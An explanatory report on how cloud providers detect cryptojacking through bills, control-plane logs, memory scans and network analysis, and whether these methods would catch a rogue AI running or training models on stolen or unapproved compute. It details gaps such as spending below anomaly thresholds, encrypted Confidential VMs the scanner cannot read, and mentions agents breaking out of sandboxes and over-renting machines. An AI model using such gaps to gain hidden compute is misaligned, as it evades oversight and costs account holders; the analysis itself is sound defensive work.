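# Detecting cryptojacking and stolen cloud computing, and whether the methods would catch rogue AI

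## What is stolen, by whom, and who can see it

Cryptojacking is using someone else's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency. It spread after 2017, when a service called Coinhive began offering ready-made mining scripts that ran in the browsers of people visiting a web page. *SoK* (Tekiner, Acar and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 42 research papers and 45 major attacks, describes a later shift to more powerful targets, including cloud servers. Cloud providers and security firms have since developed methods for finding miners on rented machines.

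Those methods interest people who study AI risk because AI systems also need computing power, which a person or the AI system itself might take without permission. Here, a rogue AI workload means the running or training of a model by an AI system, or on its behalf, without the authorisation of those responsible for it. Whether methods for detecting mining would also catch such a workload depends on what each method picks up, and so on how mining works and where it leaves traces.

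### Renting machines, and mining on them

A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) owns data centres and rents out the computers in them by the hour or the second. The customer, or tenant, rarely gets a whole computer. A program called the hypervisor divides each physical machine into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and may belong to different tenants. Tenants order machines through the control plane, an interface that accepts requests from a web page or script and also handles permissions and quotas (limits on how much a tenant may rent). Anyone with valid credentials can send these requests, and one short script can start hundreds of machines.

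A cryptocurrency records payments in blocks. To add the next block, a miner must solve a puzzle built on a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without computing it. The miner puts a value into the block, computes the hash, and repeats with a new value until the hash meets a target. *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (Trail of Bits, 2019) describes the target for Bitcoin-style schemes as a run of zero bits at the start of the hash. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, so a target of n zeros takes about 2ⁿ tries. The first miner to succeed collects newly issued coins.

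Specialised chips long ago made ordinary processors useless for mining Bitcoin. Monero, a currency that also hides who paid whom, uses an algorithm called RandomX that favours general-purpose processors. According to Tekiner and colleagues, RandomX shut out specialised chips altogether. Most cloud machines have an ordinary processor and no graphics processor (GPU), so Monero became the thieves' usual choice.

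A single machine would wait years to mine a block, so miners join a mining pool, a server that hands out portions of the work and divides the proceeds. A pool pays small, steady amounts, but every miner has to keep reporting results to it, either directly or through a relay, and this traffic is one sign detectors look for.

### Why the miner needs a victim

In November 2025, thieves broke into AWS customers' accounts and prepared to start c6a.4xlarge machines, according to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*. One of these machines has 16 virtual processors on an AMD server chip and rents for $0.612 an hour, or $14.69 a day, according to Vantage's price listing, *c6a.4xlarge*. Holori's *AWS c6a.4xlarge Price* listed the same rate in May 2026.

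How fast would it mine Monero? Kryptex's *AMD EPYC 7773X CPU*, a page from a mining pool, lists 40,000 hashes a second for a related chip that runs 128 threads at once. Sixteen threads are an eighth of that, so about 5,000 hashes a second, or 432 million a day. On 16 June 2026 Kryptex put Monero's difficulty, the average number of tries needed for one block, at 647.55 billion, the reward at 0.61 coins a block and the price at $346.61 a coin. A block was thus worth about $211, and the machine's expected income was

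432 million ÷ 647.55 billion × $211 ≈ $0.14 a day.

The rent of $14.69 is roughly a hundred times what the machine earns. At the same figures, a machine mining alone would find a block about once every four years. The inputs are rough, but no plausible correction closes the gap. The chip in Kryptex's *AMD EPYC 7742* would be an eighth faster. Spot machines, which the provider rents at a discount and may take back at any time, cost $0.281 an hour, a little under half the regular price. Kryptex's *XMR mining pool* shows the combined computing power of all Monero miners falling from 6.43 to 4.91 billion hashes a second by late July, which would give each remaining miner about 30% more coin. A bigger machine does not help, because rent rises about as fast as speed.

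The gap was narrower a few years ago, but anyone paying for the machines would still have lost nearly all their money. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, written for the cloud-security firm Sysdig, Lang (2022) traced about 40 Monero coins, worth about $8,100, to wallets of TeamTNT, a group (possibly one man) that had been breaking into cloud systems since 2019. Sysdig ran miners on various AWS machines and found a median cost of about $11,000 a coin. From these tests, rather than from invoices, it estimated that the victims' bills came to $430,000, or $53 for every dollar TeamTNT made. Any wallets Sysdig missed would raise both the victims' bills and TeamTNT's earnings.

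So mining in the cloud is profitable only when someone else pays for the machines. Each machine earns pennies, so thieves want as many as they can get. In the AWS case, they set up 14 groups of machines, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. If all 280 target machines had been the type priced above and had mined Monero (the recovered script used a different algorithm), the victim would have owed about $4,100 a day and the thieves would have earned about $40.

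Whether mining raises a victim's bill depends on how the cloud machine is priced. For *A Floating Battleground*, a study for the security firm Trend Micro, Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues ran the common mining program XMRig on their own cloud machine. Processor use rose from 13% to 100%, and the monthly cost rose from about $20 to $130 because the charge depended on how hard the machine worked. Where a tenant pays a flat hourly rate, mining on a machine that was running anyway adds almost nothing to the bill, and the damage is slower service. On the Trend Micro machine, the web service became sluggish and at times unusable.

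### Three ways in, and who pays

Stolen credentials let a thief act as the tenant. In the November 2025 campaign, the intruders had near-administrator credentials. They checked the account's quotas, tested their permissions with trial requests that start nothing, and had miners running within ten minutes. They exploited no flaw in AWS, so the breach falls on the customer's side of what the industry calls shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the tenant secures its own passwords, settings and programs. The tenant owes the bill unless the provider chooses to forgive it.

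A thief can get in without an account through vulnerable or exposed software. TeamTNT looked for database servers and container-management interfaces left open to the internet; other groups guess passwords or use published but unpatched flaws. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes attackers installing XMRig within about 48 hours of the disclosure of a flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web framework. Here too the tenant loses, first because its machines slow down and then, if the thief finds credentials stored on them, because the thief starts new machines in the tenant's name. Lang saw TeamTNT adapting its scripts to look for such credentials.

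The most common ways into a system can change quickly. In Google's figures on break-ins to its customers' systems, flaws in third-party software accounted for 2.9% of entries in the first half of 2025 and 44.5% in the second, while weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Misconfiguration made up another 21%. The figures cover some of the break-ins Google observed, and not just those by miners, so they are only a loose guide to how miners get in.

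Thieves can also get computing without a break-in by signing up as customers and never paying, or by using up a free trial's credit and signing up again under another name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* describes the case of Charles Parks, who took more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers between January and August 2021, at their expense, and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He registered many accounts under various names and companies, persuaded the providers to raise his service levels, and told one of them that his usage was for an online training company for 10,000 students. He used about $3.50 of computing for each dollar he mined. That ratio is far better than TeamTNT's, probably because he also mined Ether, which could then be mined efficiently on GPUs, but a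 paying customer would still have lost money.

The person who loses the money is usually the one with a reason to look for the theft. A tenant whose credentials leaked will eventually see a strange invoice and complain. In the Parks case the tenant was the thief, so only the providers could notice the theft.

### Where a workload can be seen

A program running on a rented machine can be observed at several layers. The table takes them from the outside in.

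| Layer | What shows there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Charges by service, region and period | The provider issues it, the tenant reads it |
| Control plane | Requests to create machines, change permissions or raise quotas, and the credentials behind them | The provider runs it; the tenant sets permissions and can read the logs |
| Network | Which addresses a machine contacts, when, and how much data passes | The provider runs the physical network; the tenant sets rules for its own part |
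| Hypervisor | Processor time and memory that each virtual machine uses | The provider alone |
| Tenant's own system | Running programs, files, commands | The tenant, or whoever has taken over the machine |
| Chip | Counts of instructions and memory accesses, power draw, temperature | The provider owns it and decides which readings a tenant may have |

The outer layers show who requested the machines and who is paying, but little about what the machines compute. Further in, a chip's counters closely reflect the computation but don't show whether anyone authorised it. Who controls each layer matters as much as what it shows. A thief with full rights on a virtual machine can switch off monitoring software inside it, and a thief with an administrator's credentials can change settings in the control plane. Neither can alter the hypervisor beneath. But providers have legal and commercial reasons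 not to read the memory of customers' machines, and some processors can encrypt that memory so that the hypervisor can't read it.

AWS's detection service, GuardDuty, picked up the November 2025 campaign at three of these layers. In the control plane, it flagged credentials used from an unusual location to make requests unusual for the account. On the network, it matched the machines' connections against a list of mining-pool domains. Inside the tenants' systems, it could recognise the mining program, but only where the customer had switched on an optional monitoring component. AWS mentions no finding from the hypervisor or the chip.

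### How to judge a detector

AWS calls its approach "highly effective" in this case but gives no count of false alarms or estimate of the campaigns it missed. Four quantities would let readers check such claims.

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. If a detector checks 100 mining machines and 10,000 innocent ones, and flags 90 of the mining machines and 50 of the innocent ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. A more sensitive setting usually raises both rates, so neither is very informative alone. The base rate is the share of real cases among everything monitored, and it largely determines what share of alerts are correct. Published tests often use samples in which miners are far more common than in any real data centre.

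Time to detection runs from the start of the workload to the alert. For the 280 machines in the example above, each hour of delay costs the victim $171, and a tenant who learned of the theft only from an invoice after 30 days would owe more than $120,000. Tekiner and colleagues point out that a miner's revenue grows in direct proportion to the time it goes unnoticed, so some miners use less of the processor to be less conspicuous. Fuentes and colleagues estimate that even a few hours on a machine can turn a profit, so other miners can be careless.

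### Four cases for AI

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, and training is computing updates to the model's weights, its internal numbers. Either can happen without authorisation, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) may start it. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident-response arm, warns that one poisoned data source or software extension can turn a trusted agent into a channel for reconnaissance and intrusion, or lead it to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

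The simplest case is stolen access to a hosted model. A company runs a large model on its own machines and charges customers for each use, and a thief sends requests with a customer's stolen key. Security firms call this LLMjacking, a term that also covers the use of exposed servers. The thief starts no machine and installs no program, so the customer has nothing to observe at most of the layers in the table. The customer can still see the bill and the log of requests, and the company that runs the model can also see the requests themselves.

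Running a model on stolen machines is closer to mining. The intruder gets in by the same routes, copies the model's weights onto the machine and leaves the model running, and defenders could in principle look for it at every layer. Thieves already want the hardware, and the November 2025 campaign set up groups of machines with GPUs and other AI chips alongside its ordinary ones. But the machine need not contact a mining pool or be busy all the time.

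In hidden training, someone inside a company, or an agent with access to its GPUs, trains a model that those in charge have not approved, perhaps within an account that runs approved work all day. Because heavy computing is normal where this happens, high load, large bills and long-running jobs are weak evidence of it, and a detector would have to tell one kind of GPU work from another.

The remaining case is a model run on machines that are paid for. Cloud miners cannot do this, because they would lose about 99 cents of every dollar they spent. An AI system could, because its work may be worth more than the rent, or whoever runs it may have money from elsewhere and no interest in profit. If the account has a plausible name and a valid means of payment, there is no victim to complain about the invoice, and the provider, unlike those that Parks defrauded, has no unpaid balance to ask about.

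## Watching bills, quotas and account activity

A thief who rents machines or calls an AI model in a customer's name adds to the customer's bill, whatever the computing is for. A detector that looks only at cost needs no list of mining programs and no access to the machines, so it could flag stolen AI computing as readily as mining. But cost figures take hours to reach the customer, and in 2026 thieves repeatedly ran up charges of tens of thousands of dollars in that time. The control plane's logs are available sooner, and a thief usually has to send the control plane several requests before any machine starts.

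### How a cost anomaly detector works

AWS's tool, Cost Anomaly Detection, divides the cost figures that customers can look up themselves into separate series. By default, each AWS service, such as virtual machines or storage, has its own series, and a company with many accounts can also track the total for each account. AWS notes that a detector that tracks only an account's total will miss a jump in storage costs if machine costs fall by the same amount.

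For each series, the tool estimates what the customer would normally have spent. AWS's *Getting Started* describes a daily adjustment for growth and for regular patterns, such as higher spending on Mondays or at the start of a month. The estimate needs at least ten days of past figures, so under the default settings a thief can use a service that is new to the tenant for ten days before the tool can flag the spending. The miners of November 2025 ran some of their programs on AWS's container service, which can start packaged programs without a virtual machine for the tenant to manage. A tenant that had only rented virtual machines would have had no spending history for that service.

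The tool used to compare the current calendar day's spending so far with the totals of earlier complete days, which could hide an excess until late in the day. In November AWS (2025) switched to a rolling window. Each time new figures come in, the tool compares spending over the last 24 hours with the equivalent 24 hours on previous days. Suppose an account spends a steady $100 an hour, or $2,400 a day, and at 01:00 a thief starts the 280 machines from the earlier example, which add $171 an hour. By 08:00 the calendar day's total is about $2,000, including $1,200 from the thief, which is still less than a normal full day. The total for the last 24 hours is about $3,600, which is 50% above normal.

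The tool calculates an anomaly's cost impact as the difference between actual and expected spending, both in dollars and as a percentage of expected spending. By default, AWS alerts the customer only if the impact exceeds both $100 and 40%. Customers can still see smaller anomalies by opening the tool.

AWS runs the tool about three times a day on figures that can be 24 hours old, so it can take up to 24 hours to detect an anomaly after the use occurs. By default, the tool emails alerts once a day. In an example from AWS, it detects an anomaly at 04:30 and includes it in the summary sent at midnight, 19½ hours later. At worst, the customer hears nothing for nearly two days, during which the 280 machines cost about $8,200. Customers can get each alert immediately if they set up a separate notification channel.

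### What a day's delay costs

Stolen access to a hosted model can cost far more per hour than that. In February 2026 someone stole a Gemini API key from a software firm in Mexico with three developers. Google uses the key, a string of characters, to identify which customer to charge for use of its AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, the firm normally spent $180 a month, and the thief ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours.

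That is an average of $1,715 an hour on an account that usually spent $6 a day. With up-to-the-minute figures, a detector using AWS's default thresholds could have raised an alert in under four minutes. With figures 24 hours old, the thief would have spent about $41,000 before the detector received any data on the theft. A better statistical model would not have helped, because the theft was obvious as soon as the figures arrived.

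Other detectors have different delays. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the detector forecasts each day's usage from the previous 60 days and flags a total outside the expected range. Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* says this check runs 36 hours after the day ends, so that the figures are complete. Usage just after midnight is therefore not checked for 60 hours. DoiT, which sells cost-monitoring software, checks sooner because it reads usage data as well as billing data. The table applies each delay to the Gemini theft.

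| Detector | Time from use to detection | Cost at $1,715 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 36 to 60 hours | $62,000 up to the whole $82,000 |
| AWS | Up to 24 hours | Up to $41,000 |
| DoiT, billing data | Within 12 hours in most cases | Up to $21,000 |
| DoiT, usage data | A check every 30 minutes | About $860 between checks |

Victims' accounts from 2026 show the same delay. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a developer writing as zanbezi reports having set a cost anomaly alert and a budget alert for spending above €80. Both alerts came a few hours late, and by the time the developers reacted the bill had reached about €28,000. They shut off access, but the bill rose to more than €54,000 as Google's reporting caught up. At the attack's average rate, the last €26,000 was about six hours of earlier use that had not yet been reported. Google refused to reduce the charges, which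 it treated as valid because they came from the developers' own project.

Alerts also depend on someone reading them promptly. In *Unauthorized Gemini API charges on May 2, 2026 (MXN $40K+)*, a developer in Mexico reports a theft that took place early on the Saturday of a holiday weekend. Google sent a budget alert at 4:51 in the morning and an anomaly alert at 9:06, by which time the cost had reached 40,266 pesos (about $2,000) against an expected 316. The developer didn't notice either message until later. The alerts didn't stop the thief, since a Google budget alert does not block further use.

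These cases show how much a thief can spend before anyone reacts, from about $2,000 in the holiday-weekend theft to more than $82,000 in the February one. *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours* is another small company's report of charges on a project that had never used Gemini in production. TechRadar describes a developer who revoked a key within minutes of the alert and still owed $15,400. The cases can't show how often alerts fail, because most of the figures come from victims, often on forums where they were asking for refunds, and people who caught a theft after $50 have less reason to post.

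AWS's anomaly detector used to miss some of this spending. Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models from several companies, listed charges for models such as Anthropic's Claude as sales by an outside vendor, and the detector did not cover outside vendors. AWS advised customers in its user guide to set a budget for those charges instead. In August, AWS (2026) extended the detector to third-party models on Bedrock, with no setup required.

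The change came too late for a three-person agency described in InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Thieves took its access keys from a virtual machine and ran up $14,000 in charges for Claude on Bedrock in one day. InfoQ reports advice to use Cost Anomaly Detection as a safety net, but at the time of the theft the tool would have missed it under any settings. An AWS budget would have counted the charges, but budgets rely on the same delayed figures.

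### Theft that stays inside normal spending

The Gemini thief spent as fast as possible. A thief who spent the same amount more slowly, on a larger account, might never set off an alert.

Tunvall and Dubrowin, two AWS employees, suggest alert thresholds for accounts of various sizes in their guide *AWS Cost Management*. For an account that spends $15,000 a day, they suggest an alert only when an anomaly exceeds both $2,000 and 20% of expected spending. Stealing slowly won't keep a thief under the dollar threshold indefinitely, because an anomaly's impact adds up from day to day and eventually passes any fixed sum. The percentage doesn't add up, because expected spending accumulates alongside the excess. So a thief on this account has to stay below 20%, or $3,000 a day, to avoid an alert.

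At $2,900 a day, the thief takes $87,000 in 30 days without triggering an alert, slightly more than the Gemini thief took in two days. That money would rent 197 of the machines priced earlier. On an account that spends $50 a day, with the 40% threshold the guide suggests for small accounts, a thief staying below the threshold would get less than $20 a day.

Tracking each service separately reduces how much unauthorized spending can go unnoticed, because 20% of one service's spending is less than 20% of the total. Lower thresholds would reduce it further but cause more false alarms. Tunvall and Dubrowin advise starting with wide thresholds because they consider missing a few anomalies at first better than being overwhelmed.

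The thief can also increase spending gradually. In the post that launched the tool, Cabrera, then its product manager, says that it detects gradual, consistent increases as well as sudden spikes. AWS publishes no test of this claim, and a baseline that allows for growth has to accept some increases. If the thief on the $15,000 account raised total spending by 2% a week, the theft would reach about $3,300 a day after ten weeks. Legitimate spending might grow just as fast at a company that is hiring or gaining customers.

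Irregular spending also makes misuse harder to detect. AWS rates an anomaly's severity against the account's past variation, so a large spike on an account with erratic spending can be rated low. Companies that train AI models have erratic bills, which rise during training runs and fall between them. If a company pays a fixed fee for reserved GPUs, an employee or an AI agent can run unapproved training on them in idle hours without increasing the bill.

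Cost alerts are no help when the thief, or an AI system, has opened the account, because they go to the account holder.

### Caps that stop the spending

Google responded to the runaway bills by capping spending. A Google employee told zanbezi on the company's developer forum that Gemini API users in the lowest paid tier could now spend $250 a month before Google cut them off, though the spending figures lagged by about ten minutes. The February theft ran up $1,715 an hour, or $286 every ten minutes, so this cap would have held it to about $540.

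A spending cap protects a customer only if the provider doesn't raise it automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes the case of Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant whose account had a $2,000 limit. An attacker found a program he had published months earlier and sent it more than 60,000 requests, which it passed to Gemini at his expense. When the spending passed $1,000, Google automatically moved him to a higher tier with a limit of at least $20,000. His bill reached A$25,672 overnight, though Google appears to have since waived it.

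*Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes two more tools, which Google announced on 28 July. Early anomaly alerts compare each service's daily spending in a project with a baseline built from the project's history. They use near-real-time estimates, while standard alerts use billing figures, which arrive later. Customers can set their own thresholds only for standard alerts (Google Cloud, *View and manage cost anomalies*).

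The second tool is a spend cap that the customer sets. When a month's spending on one service in one project reaches the cap, Google blocks further billable use of that service there until someone lifts the block. For AI services, the block takes effect within minutes.

Both tools cover the Gemini API, Google's Agent Platform, and two services that run customers' programs on demand, Cloud Run and Cloud Run Functions, but not ordinary virtual machines. The caps could therefore stop a thief with a stolen Gemini key, but a thief who starts virtual machines to mine or to run a copied model faces only the slower standard alerts.

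A spending cap stops the customer's legitimate use along with the thief's, so a company whose product depends on Gemini will probably set it well above normal spending, and a thief can use up the difference. Someone with broad permissions could also move to a project without a cap, or lift the cap with one click. A cap limits an AI agent that rents computing through its operator's account only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to change billing settings.

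### Requests that come before the bill

A thief has to sign in, find out what the credentials allow, check the quota and request a machine before running up any charges. The control plane logs each of these steps. Charges start only when the machine runs, and the provider then has to calculate them from usage data. On AWS, according to InfoQ, a request to create a machine appears in the log within minutes, and the machine's cost appears about a day later.

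In 2023 Microsoft described attacks in which miners took over Azure customers' accounts, costing the victims more than $300,000 in computing fees. Some thieves first raised the customer's quota, in some cases up to a month before they started any machines. Microsoft's incident responders treat quota increases as one of the first signs to look for, particularly when several come close together or apply to regions (areas where the provider has data centres) that the customer doesn't normally use. Requesting an increase is risky for the thief, because increases are reviewed and some need a support ticket.

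Other thieves lacked permission to raise quotas and used up whatever was available, region by region. This also leaves a trace, because a user who runs out of quota produces a burst of failed requests for different kinds of machine.

In one attack, the thief created GPU machines in one region after another over a three-hour period, repeating the pattern across several hijacked subscriptions (the units in which Azure groups a customer's machines and charges). The user accounts involved had never created a machine before, nobody had used GPUs in those environments, and the regions were unusual for them. Thieves also installed GPU drivers on many machines at once through an Azure feature made for that purpose.

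Some thieves moved a hijacked subscription to another tenant, often one they controlled. The machines' activity log moves with the subscription, and Azure records later changes to tenant-level permissions in the new tenant, where the victim's administrators can't easily see them. The transfer request is unusual, and Microsoft has an alert for it.

These signs may give weeks of warning if the thief has to raise a quota. In the November 2025 campaign, however, the existing quotas were large enough, and AWS found miners running within ten minutes of the break-in. The intruders' trial requests cost nothing, so they could never have appeared on a bill, but AWS suggests that organisations that don't normally make such requests watch for them. When mining starts within minutes, an alert to a person is unlikely to stop the first machines, but an automatic rule that refuses expensive types of machine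 would.

These signs also work well for detecting AI workloads on stolen machines. The GPUs that Microsoft found miners abusing most, NVIDIA's T4, V100 and A100, also run AI models, and a request for a hundred of them looks the same whether the thief plans to mine or run AI. Microsoft's alert for the mass creation of GPU machines mentions mining in its name, but the pattern it detects isn't specific to mining.

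A rogue AI might create machines more slowly than a cryptominer would. Microsoft argues that miners have to create machines very quickly to make the attack profitable, and that this haste produces visible patterns. An AI system that wanted to keep one model running would need far fewer machines and could start them one at a time, in a region the tenant already uses. It would still have some reason to hurry, since the tenant might change the stolen password at any moment.

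An AI agent with its own valid credentials poses a different problem. InfoQ reports that in May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a small network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, and then repeated the order several times. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged $6,531 to a credit card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

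An alert for stolen credentials would have missed this, because the agent was using access it had been given. An alert on the creation of large machines would have gone off within minutes. For agents, the useful control-plane rules are therefore those that check what is requested rather than who is asking. InfoQ recommends putting each agent in a separate account, where a rule can block large machines and unused AI models without affecting anything else.

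A thief who steals access to hosted models skips most of these steps because they need no machines. Until 2025, AWS customers had to enable a model before using it, and defenders could have watched for that step. AWS then made all models available by default, so defenders have to rely on records of the model requests, which AWS can log as they happen.

Hidden training is hardest to detect from control-plane activity inside a company that develops AI. Its engineers create GPU machines every day and request more quota whenever a project grows, and an unapproved job may run on machines that are already on. Microsoft recommends extra alerts on new machines and quota increases for environments where both are uncommon, and it calls such alerts highly specific to each environment. It gives no false-positive rates for them.

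## Recognising mining software in memory and in network traffic

A detector can't distinguish a miner from any other busy program using account records. It has to find the mining software in the machine's memory or recognise the messages the software exchanges with a mining pool. Both methods work well against miners because a mining program can't change certain parts of its behaviour and still earn money.

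### How Google scans a customer's memory

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection, which became generally available in 2022, runs in the hypervisor, where an intruder inside the virtual machine can't switch it off. It reads the virtual machine's memory from outside while the machine keeps running, and Google Cloud says this uses none of the machine's processor time. Peacock, who was the product manager responsible for the service, claims in *Announcing Virtual Machine Threat Detection now generally available to Cloud customers* (2022) that intruders can't detect when a scan takes place.

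The service scans each machine as soon as it is created and every 30 minutes after that. The first scan will usually happen before a thief has installed anything, so a miner can run for up to half an hour before a scan could find it. At the rent used earlier, 280 machines cost $86 for half an hour, compared with up to $8,200 by the time an AWS cost alert arrives.

The scanner looks for miners in two ways, one of which is to compare hashes. An operating system divides memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. The scanner computes a hash of each page and looks it up in a database built from known mining programs. According to Google Cloud's *Execution*, a guide to these alerts, the alert names the matching program and gives the percentage of pages that matched. The published list covers about 70 programs, including XMRig.

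Searching memory can find miners disguised by packing, a common technique. A packed program is stored compressed or encrypted and unpacks itself when it runs. A search of the disk may miss it, but its real instructions have to appear in memory because the processor can't run the packed form. Park's *Cryptomining Attacks and Techniques* summarises an analysis by the software company VMware, which found that miners use packing more extensively than ransomware does.

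Page hashes are precise, but they fail if someone rebuilds XMRig from its public source code with a different compiler, because the pages change. VMware's analysts therefore wrote signatures for XMRig's libraries as compiled on various Linux distributions, and found those libraries in 89% of the miners they examined. Most thieves evidently reuse the same code, so even a short list of signatures is useful.

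The scanner also searches memory for patterns described in YARA, a language for writing rules that recognise malware. Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* lists ten such rules for mining. Six look for particular mining programs or for Monero miners in general, and four look for the algorithm a miner computes.

If a program triggers both methods on the same day, Google combines the results into one alert. In Google's example, a program matches a page hash from XMRig 6.12.2 and four rules, one for Monero miners, one for XMRig and two for algorithms. Agreement between the methods makes an accidental match less likely, though both read the same memory. Google rates each kind of alert as high severity by default. The scanner also uses the names of running programs, their processor use and the processor's event counters, which the next section covers.

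### Why a constant is better evidence than a name

A thief can easily rename a mining program without slowing it down, so a rule that looks for a process called "xmrig" catches only thieves who leave the name unchanged.

The algorithm is much harder to change. A hash function mixes its input with fixed numbers, called constants, that its designers chose. Blake2, one of the functions that RandomX uses, starts from eight 64-bit constants. If a miner changed one bit of one constant, all its hashes would differ from those that everyone else computes for the same input. The pool checks submitted results, so it would reject these and pay nothing. A thief can therefore rename the miner, rebuild it or rewrite it in another language, but it still has to use the same constants.

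This makes a proof-of-work constant strong but not conclusive evidence. RandomX uses Blake2 and the AES cipher, but both also appear in ordinary encryption and file-checking software, so a rule that looked for either one alone would flag many innocent programs. One of Google's rules looks for mining software that uses both. A miner needs the constant only while computing, and doesn't have to keep it in memory in the form that a rule searches for.

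Other patterns are weaker evidence because legitimate software can also contain them. Peacock reports that Google's rules once flagged a customer's antivirus program as a miner. The program was looking up the addresses of many mining pools to protect against them. He mentions "a few surprising false positives" of this kind but gives no rate.

### What the scanner cannot read

Google's scanner doesn't support machines with Arm processors, and its coverage of miners that run on Windows is limited. It is also part of a security package that customers have to buy, which a thief who opens his own account has no reason to do. The scanner is on by default for customers who subscribed to the Premium tier after 15 July 2022, but an administrator can switch it off for a project. A thief with an administrator's credentials could therefore disable it through the control plane, without defeating it inside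 the machine.

The scanner also can't read Confidential VMs, Google's name for virtual machines with encrypted memory. Loutfi (2023), in *Why you need to protect your confidential virtual machine from itself*, explains that hypervisors traditionally had access to all the data and code of the machines they ran, because managing them seemed to require it. In a Confidential VM, the processor encrypts data before writing it to main memory, using a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. A scanner would find only encrypted bytes there, with no page hashes or constants to match.

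Customers buy confidential machines so that they don't have to trust the provider with their data. The technology can't make an exception for a scanner that looks only for miners, because the scanner would need the same access as a provider that wanted to read everything. Google also rules out scanning these machines by policy. According to Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, VM Threat Detection never processes their memory.

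A thief who has broken into an existing machine can't turn this protection on, because Google doesn't allow customers to convert a running machine into a Confidential VM. A thief who can create machines can choose it from the start. The control plane's records would show that choice, but they wouldn't be enough to identify a thief, because legitimate customers such as banks and hospitals can make the same choice.

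How much AI activity the scanner could miss depends on which encrypted machines come with GPUs. Google Cloud made one with a single NVIDIA H100 generally available in July 2025, and one with a single RTX PRO 6000 in August 2026. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out running a job across a cluster of these machines, and it also rules out Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. An intruder could therefore run a medium-sized model or fine-tune a small one on one of these machines without the scanner detecting it, but could not train a large model there, because that takes many GPUs working together.

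### What passes between a miner and its pool

Even when a machine's memory is encrypted, the provider, or a company watching the edge of its own network, can see which addresses the machine contacts and when. Park reports that VMware considers network analysis the best way to find cryptojacking.

The simplest network check compares each outgoing connection with a list of known pool addresses. It still works when the messages are encrypted, because the network needs the destination address to deliver them. It fails when the miner connects through a proxy that relays messages to the pool, because the victim's traffic then shows only the proxy's address. According to Park, many samples of mining malware connect this way. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *CryptoCatch* that some pools are private and others change their addresses often.

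*MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such lists lag behind. The researchers ran their detector, also called MineShark, on all the internet traffic of a university campus from March to December 2023, alongside the commercial systems already in place. The detector found 105 pool addresses before the commercial systems did. Those systems took an average of five more days to block pools with unencrypted traffic and 19 more days to block those with encrypted traffic, and they never detected 13 of the addresses. VirusTotal, a service that collects reports on suspicious files and addresses, had already linked only 28% of the 105 to mining. The count includes only pools that the detector found first, so it doesn't show how often the commercial systems were ahead.

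A detector can also search unencrypted traffic for the standard keywords of Stratum, the protocol that miners and pools mostly use. The miner registers with the pool, and the pool sends it a job. The miner searches for a solution and submits it, and the pool confirms the result. The pool sends new jobs from time to time for as long as the connection lasts. On the campus, a keyword search would have worked for more than 80% of the mining connections.

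Encryption hides the keywords. When a connection starts, the server normally presents a certificate that may contain its name, but about 70% of the pools with encrypted traffic used a newer version of the encryption standard that hides the certificate too. Half of the remaining pools had certificates with no words suggesting mining.

The pattern of mining messages is harder to hide. In one unencrypted connection that Xi and colleagues show, a job takes 302 bytes, a submitted result 217 and a confirmation 105, with 66-byte acknowledgements in between. Encryption changes the sizes somewhat, and a faster miner submits results more often, but the order stays the same. MineShark records the size, timing and direction of each packet in a window of 50, then uses a neural network trained on mining traffic to look for the repeating pattern.

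Xi and colleagues tested MineShark on kinds of disguise they had left out of its training data. It detected 97.3% of samples sent through proxies built to get round censorship, and 90.5% when they altered the traffic in the way that earlier research had found most effective. CJ-Sniffer, an older system that looks only at the intervals between incoming packets, detected 84.4% of undisguised mining samples and 14.8% of those sent through the proxies. Xi and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and they acknowledge that MineShark is not guaranteed to detect traffic designed to exploit its model's weaknesses.

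On the live network, false alarms were a bigger problem than disguise. MineShark examined about 10,000 windows of traffic a second. At that volume, the 0.1% false-positive rate it achieved in tests would produce about 860,000 false alarms a day. MineShark therefore drops an address if nearly all the flagged connections to it resembled mining only once. This left about 100 suspicious addresses a day, and the team confirmed a new mining pool roughly once every three days.

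To settle doubtful cases, MineShark contacts the address as a miner would and checks whether it replies in Stratum, the protocol mining pools use. Shi and colleagues use the same step and report that it cut false positives to below 5%, compared with about 30% for the industry. They tested on roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, so these figures would not hold on a real network, where mining is rare. A reply in Stratum is still good evidence however rare mining is, because few servers use the protocol for any other reason. A proxy that relays messages may reply in the same way and be detected, but one that accepts only its owner's machines will not.

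### Checking traffic against the blockchain

Whenever a miner adds a block to a cryptocurrency's blockchain, the puzzle that other miners were working on becomes obsolete, and each mining pool has to send its miners a new job at once. Monero adds a block about every two minutes, at unpredictable times that anyone can look up afterwards. A connection that keeps receiving data just after new blocks appear probably leads to a mining pool.

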